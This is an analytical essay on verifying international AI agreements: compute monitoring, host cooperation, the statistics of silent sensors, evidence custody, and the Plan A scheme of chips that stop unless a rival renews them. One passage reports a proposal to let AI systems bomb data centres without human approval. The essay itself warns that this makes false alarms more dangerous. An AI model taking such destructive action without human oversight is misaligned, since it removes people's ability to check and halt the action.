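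The pattern of power use over time might indicate whether the host is training a model or serving customers, since customer demand rises and falls during the day while a training run continues overnight. But the host could fill the quiet hours with other work or smooth its power draw with batteries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that classifying work from measurements such as power use will be difficult against a state. It suggests that temporary access to the host's code could help by giving the monitor correctly labelled examples of each kind of work, but a host that refuses access won't provide them.

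Authors disagree about how much a monitor can verify without the host's cooperation. Baker and colleagues list intelligence gathering as one of the layers that could verify compliance alone if fully developed, and think a state might be able to do this without the other side's help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verification needs some participation from the monitored countries. It also suggests concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments would have to take part.

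The disagreement matters less for a rule about the existence of large facilities. If an agreement banned new sites above 100 megawatts, outsiders could look for construction. If it required certain known sites to shut down, they could look for cold cooling equipment. A limit on how chips are used is harder to verify from outside, because neither satellites nor sales records show which jobs the chips are running. An informant might reveal this, but a monitor can't count on having one in every data centre.

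Outside evidence may also support a limit on training runs if the limit is high compared with what a state could hide. Suppose the monitor is confident of finding any secret site with more than 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site of that size would take nearly eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so a ban on runs that large would be fairly safe from a single hidden site. The same site could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so a ban at that level would not be safe.

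The known sites would need a separate check, since any large one could break either rule without changing its appearance. Better training methods would also weaken the higher limit. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved each year, after three years the hidden site could achieve in about one year what would take eight years today.

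## Which assumptions about consent fail when a host objects?

Evidence from outside a data centre rarely shows what its chips are doing, so a monitor needs the host's help for as long as the agreement lasts. A host might sign the agreement, then later turn away a repair crew and dispute a failed check without saying it has changed its mind. Monitoring designs assume that the host will keep doing eight things.

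| The host | Designs that depend on this | What the monitor sees if it stops | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the monitor install and repair equipment | Taps, power meters, seals | Refused visits and more and more dead sensors | Procedure: spares on site, repair deadlines |
| Keeps the equipment running | All on-site sensors | Overdue reports | Technology: backup power and links |
| Keeps and releases records | Commitments, training transcripts, compute logs | A hash with no matching record | Technology and procedure: copies held elsewhere |
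| Answers challenges on time | Reruns, memory tests, short-notice inspections | Late answers with plausible excuses | Procedure: agreed deadlines |
| Doesn't pressure its operating staff | Host-run stations, developers' logs, interviews | Possibly nothing | Technology: signing at the sensor; politics: protection for informants |
| Accepts the agreed limits on secrecy | Redacted data, isolated checking computers | More redactions, newly closed rooms | Procedure: a fixed list of exemptions |
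| Accepts the monitor's reading of a fault | Almost every design | An argument about whose equipment failed | Procedure: joint tests, a third party |
| Stays in the agreement | Everything except outside evidence | Notice of withdrawal, or expelled inspectors | Mostly politics |

A host can quietly obstruct monitoring by blocking repairs. If a data centre has 1,000 taps and each has a 10% chance of failing in a year, a host that turns repair crews away for two years will lose about 190 taps without touching any of them. An agreement could discourage this by requiring the host to switch off any chips whose tap has failed.

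The monitor also has to detect when the host drops hashes before they leave the building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that the taps could sign running summaries of their earlier hashes. If the host dropped any, the next summary wouldn't match the hashes that arrived.

How to interpret a late answer depends on the test. In a memory test, the delay itself is the evidence. When the monitor asks for a record the host has already committed to, a delay doesn't help the host forge the record, but it does give the host more time to continue a violation.

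Pressure on staff is harder to notice because it may not leave a gap in the data. If a technician measures a clean filter because his manager told him to, his report will still be complete, on time and correctly signed.

Limits on secrecy can also change after the parties have agreed on them. A host might declare that 5% of its million chips now do military work and are off limits. This could be true, since the same cluster can serve customers and intelligence agencies. But 50,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The agreement would therefore have to limit how many chips the host can exempt, as well as what it can hide about them.

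No procedure can keep a determined host in an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, and the British research centre VERTIC, says that verification can do little to deter a state that doesn't mind being caught. It recommends detecting preparations early and having other defences ready in case deterrence fails.

### What does a silent sensor prove?

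Suppose the monitor thinks there is a 1% chance that the host is tampering with its sensors this week. A given sensor has a 90% chance of going silent if the host is tampering, and a 2% chance of going silent from an innocent fault if it isn't. Out of 10,000 such weeks, the host would tamper in 100, and the sensor would go silent in 90 of those. Innocent faults would silence it in 198 of the other 9,900. If the sensor goes silent, the probability of tampering is therefore 90/288, or about 31%.

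Each additional silent sensor multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.90/0.02, or 45, if the sensors fail independently:

odds of tampering = prior odds × 45^*n*

where *n* is the number of silent sensors. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so two silent sensors raise them to 2,025 to 99, a probability of 95%.

Innocent faults may not be independent, as with Russia's silent stations in 2019. If an innocent fault that silences one sensor has a 50% chance of silencing the other too, the chance of losing both innocently is 1% instead of 0.04%. The probability of tampering when both sensors are silent is then only 45%.

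The answer also depends on how suspicious the monitor was beforehand.

| Chance of tampering before the silence | After one silent sensor | After two, independent faults | After two, shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 67% | 7% |
| 1% | 31% | 95% | 45% |
| 10% | 83% | 99.6% | 90% |

A friendly government that starts at 0.1% and a hostile one that starts at 10% can therefore disagree completely about the same silent sensor without either making a mistake, so it is unrealistic to expect the host to accept the monitor's reading of every fault.

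A host can also exploit the calculation by letting its equipment become unreliable. If innocent outages happen 20% of the time instead of 2%, one silent sensor raises the probability of tampering from 1% to only 4%. The monitor therefore needs a limit on total downtime, whatever the cause. Giving sensors separate power supplies and lines, and buying them from different manufacturers, also helps by making them less likely to fail together.

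These failure rates are invented. Cankaya's draft calls for testing the equipment before deployment to learn which false alarms it typically produces and why. It also calls for the parties to agree on an investigation that always ends by attributing the fault to error or malice. That may be impossible. If a disk has burned out, investigators might never establish whether somebody did it deliberately.

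### Rules for missing data

The strictest rule counts every missing record as a breach, because a host will destroy an incriminating record if losing it carries a lighter penalty than the violation it would reveal. But honest hosts lose records too. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At one million checks, a host that accidentally loses one record in 100,000 would fail about 10 a day. If each counted as a breach, the agreement would probably collapse within a week.

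The parties could instead allow a certain number of failures, such as 20 a day. An honest host that averages 10 would exceed this limit on about one day in 600, if the failures are independent. But a dishonest host with the same equipment could deliberately fail another 10 checks a day. If the monitor checks one record in 1,000, that host could hide about 10,000 records a day, or 3.65 million a year.

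An annual limit leaves much less room to hide records, because random variation partly cancels out over a year. The honest host would expect 3,650 failures, give or take about 60, so it would almost never exceed a limit of 3,900. The dishonest host could then add only about 250 failures, enough to hide about 250,000 records. But the host might use up the whole allowance in January, and the monitor would learn only later that the host had exceeded the limit, so a sensible agreement would have both daily and annual limits.

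The host may also be able to replace a lost record by rerunning the job and matching the original hash. An allowance could therefore cover only records that the host can't regenerate.

#### Investigating in steps

A graded investigation starts with a small demand and asks for more if the answer is unsatisfactory. For a silent tap, the steps might be:

1. The host explains the fault and sends any backup data.
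2. The host admits the monitor's technicians.
3. The host switches off the chips behind the tap until it works.
4. If the host refuses, the other party suspends something that it provides under the agreement.

In his War on the Rocks article on verifying AI agreements, Mark Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending access to markets as possible consequences. The parties would decide in advance what counts as a serious breach.

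Each step also gives the monitor evidence about tampering, because an honest host is more likely to cooperate than a tampering one. Suppose an honest host would admit technicians within two days 95% of the time, and a tampering host 30% of the time. After one sensor goes silent, the probability of tampering is 31%. It falls to 13% if the host admits the technicians and rises to 86% if the host refuses. A tampering host that knows this will try to cover up the tampering before admitting them, so a short deadline makes cooperation more informative.

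The deadline should also depend on how much the host could compute during the silence. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s need about three days to perform 10^24 FLOP, but a million need only 42 minutes, which is too little time for technicians to arrive. At the largest sites, the agreement would therefore have to require the host to switch off the chips before the investigation, even though the host would then lose money on every innocent fault.

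### Giving the evidence to a third party

A host that leaves the agreement can't destroy the evidence if somebody else holds a copy. Daley imagines a technical secretariat, governed jointly by the parties, that would receive narrowly specified records or reports of chip use. It would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match.

In Cankaya's design, by contrast, the records stay with the host. This protects the host's secrets better and leaves the evidence more exposed.

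As a compromise, the host could hand over only a sample of its data. Each day the monitor would choose 0.1% of the previous day's hashes, and the host would give the third party an encrypted copy of the matching data. For the 100,000 chips in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate, this would come to about 1,260 terabytes a year, which would fit on 63 20-terabyte hard drives. If the host later refused to hand over new samples, the third party would still have the earlier ones.

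The parties would then have to decide who could decrypt the data. They could split the key among the host, the monitor and the third party. If decryption required all three shares, the host could block it by withholding its own. If it required any two, the monitor and the third party could read the host's secrets without its permission. Third-party custody therefore solves the problem of a host changing its mind only if the host gives up its veto beforehand. The host will do that only if it trusts the third party not to collude with the monitor.

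Custody also can't extend the record. Iran's camera recordings would have ended in June 2022 whoever held them.

### Chips that stop unless a rival renews them

The most radical proposal makes a host's computing depend on its continued compliance. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. It presents this agreement, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction.

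Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how Plan A would be enforced. American AI chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. New American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and new Chinese ones would be in Canada. If either country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

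In a simple version, each message would be a signed licence for a fixed period, like the three-monthly updates that a guarantee processor might require. The length of the licence matters a lot. The table assumes that a million H100s run at 40% of full speed and that one renewal in 1,000 fails for innocent reasons.

| Length of licence | Most computing possible after the rival stops renewing | Accidental shutdowns |
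|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | About 9 a year |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | About 1 every 3 years |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | About 1 every 250 years |

The licences have the same weaknesses as other controls built into chips. *5 plan a scenarios* notes that an owner might disable them and that there is no good answer for chips already in use. The monitor also has to detect violations, since a country that doesn't know it is being cheated will keep sending the messages. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the optimistic case for verification. About 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection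 and large-scale monitoring has not begun or is behind schedule.

#### False alarms and hesitation

Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that the signs of a dangerous advance in AI would be much less clear, and that experts would disagree about them. Friedman adds that valuable, undefended data centres could tempt a country to strike first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. If a country attacked when two sensors were silent and the probability of tampering was 95%, one such attack in 20 would be a mistake.

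The renewable licence has an advantage because a country can restart chips after a false alarm but can't restore a bombed building. An agreement could require a temporary halt before any destruction, but the halt would not stop a host that had already disabled the control on its chips.

Forethought worries more that the victim of a violation would hesitate to respond. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing and destroying much of both countries' computing. Each side's fear of retaliation keeps the peace in nuclear deterrence, but under Plan A the same fear might lead the victim to tolerate the violation.

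The time to decide would also shrink. Forethought reports the plan's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compute would grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. This estimate is rough and concerns something that has never happened, but if it is approximately right, an explosion in 2040 could finish before a two-day deadline for admitting technicians expired.

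Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove human hesitation and make a false alarm far more dangerous. Its other suggestion seems safer. The parties would limit compute growth and let software improve slowly instead, so that a country leaving the agreement would have less compute to race with.

#### Using the switch for other reasons

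*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that a country could stop its rival's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from shutting down both countries' chips. An unstable American president might shut them down on impulse. The plan has no detailed procedure for settling disputes between governments before they reach that point. In the scenario, the two presidents argue, threaten each other and eventually agree.

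Forethought, by contrast, assumes that each country would keep some chips in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the agreement. Destroying all the other chips would reduce China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth, so China would have a reason not to use the switch, even against a real violation. Both arguments could be right, since one is about the damage to each economy and the other is about each country's share of the remaining chips.

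A member of the Plan A team responded to *Is it Actually a Deal?* by arguing that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose better institutions. This answers the claim that the plan is worse than nothing, but doesn't explain why a government would accept the risk. Governments usually want to know how they can contest an accusation before they give a rival power over their economy.

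#### Sovereignty and surveillance

Friedman argues that China's leaders might understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places instead of countries with their own interests. The plan's supporters can reply that it creates no global regulator, and that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. This arrangement protects a country's right to make rules, but a foreign government could still stop that country's chips.

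Other critics fear surveillance by their own governments. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that monitoring AI data centres through taps could let a government read nearly everything people do with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the proposed rules with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. The comparison works well for chip factories and sales but less well for taps on AI services, because the contents of a conversation reveal much more than a record of who bought a chip. Exporting only hashes would address part of this concern, but the host, and any government that can give it orders, could still read the stored data.

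#### Sabotage before the break

A country planning to leave could prepare in secret. Forethought describes a defector that compromises the monitoring, disables the shutdown controls, and copies its model weights and research elsewhere before anyone destroys its data centres. It might also send troops to defend the data centres.

*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's co-authors, answers the last point by explaining the choice of Mongolia and Canada. A country can't easily defend data centres next to its rival, so it would do better to destroy them itself as it left, which wouldn't require bombing, than let the rival capture them. This answer addresses the loss of the buildings but not the copied weights.

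The co-author also estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, and that a covert project has about a 20% chance of overtaking the agreement or being on course to do so. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that even the plan's supporters worry more about losing consent than about undetected cheating. Friedman would begin with narrower duties, concessions that either side can reverse, third-party dispute resolution and withdrawal periods. Such an agreement would constrain AI less, but a state could leave it without anyone destroying anything.

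### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. In his example, the United States and China agree to declare large training runs in advance. If the monitor gets better at analysing the host's data, it can detect more violations but also learn more about the host's research plans and the reliability of its computing. The host responds by releasing less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the host's fear of spying.

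Daley's historical example is the 1963 test-ban talks, in which the United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors needed to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, where they could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

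The example shows that the same visit can provide both assurance and intelligence. Better seismometers should have made agreement easier, and the example doesn't show that better monitoring made it harder. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors a year, one of them a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a 7% chance of finding it. If better seismometers cut the number of suspicious tremors to 20, three inspections would have a 15% chance. The Soviet offer of three inspections would then have given the United States more assurance than its own demand for seven had before.

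Daley's account of the politics is more persuasive. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a test ban could assume it was easy and call the treaty unverifiable, while supporters could stress the difficulty and the risk of being caught. Better instruments wouldn't have satisfied opponents, because they could always assume a larger cavity.

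His argument also applies better to AI than to seismology, because analysts can find both violations and secrets in the same records. Suppose a host with 10,000 H100s reports its total compute use every day. The monitor could notice a suspicious change quickly, but a rival could use a year's 365 reports to work out when the host starts large experiments and how often its equipment fails. Monthly reports would reveal much less, but the host could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP between reports.

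The problem is smaller when the monitor receives only a fixed, narrow answer. Better software can't extract a research plan from a well-made hash, and a zero-knowledge proof limits what the monitor learns however it analyses the proof. Improving these methods could increase assurance without increasing exposure. Daley's general requirement, which he calls filterability, is that the host should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed, and that the answer about compliance should be separable from everything else. He considers this unproven against a state, which could also combine the answers with satellite pictures, hiring records and other intelligence.

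Daley therefore wants the parties to test monitoring systems together before their negotiating positions harden. They would agree on which attacks to consider, disclose who paid for the tests, and publish what remains uncertain without giving instructions for cheating. An international Group of Scientific Experts did similar work for the test-ban treaty, but it took two decades. Daley thinks an AI version would need to work in short cycles that the parties could revise, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.
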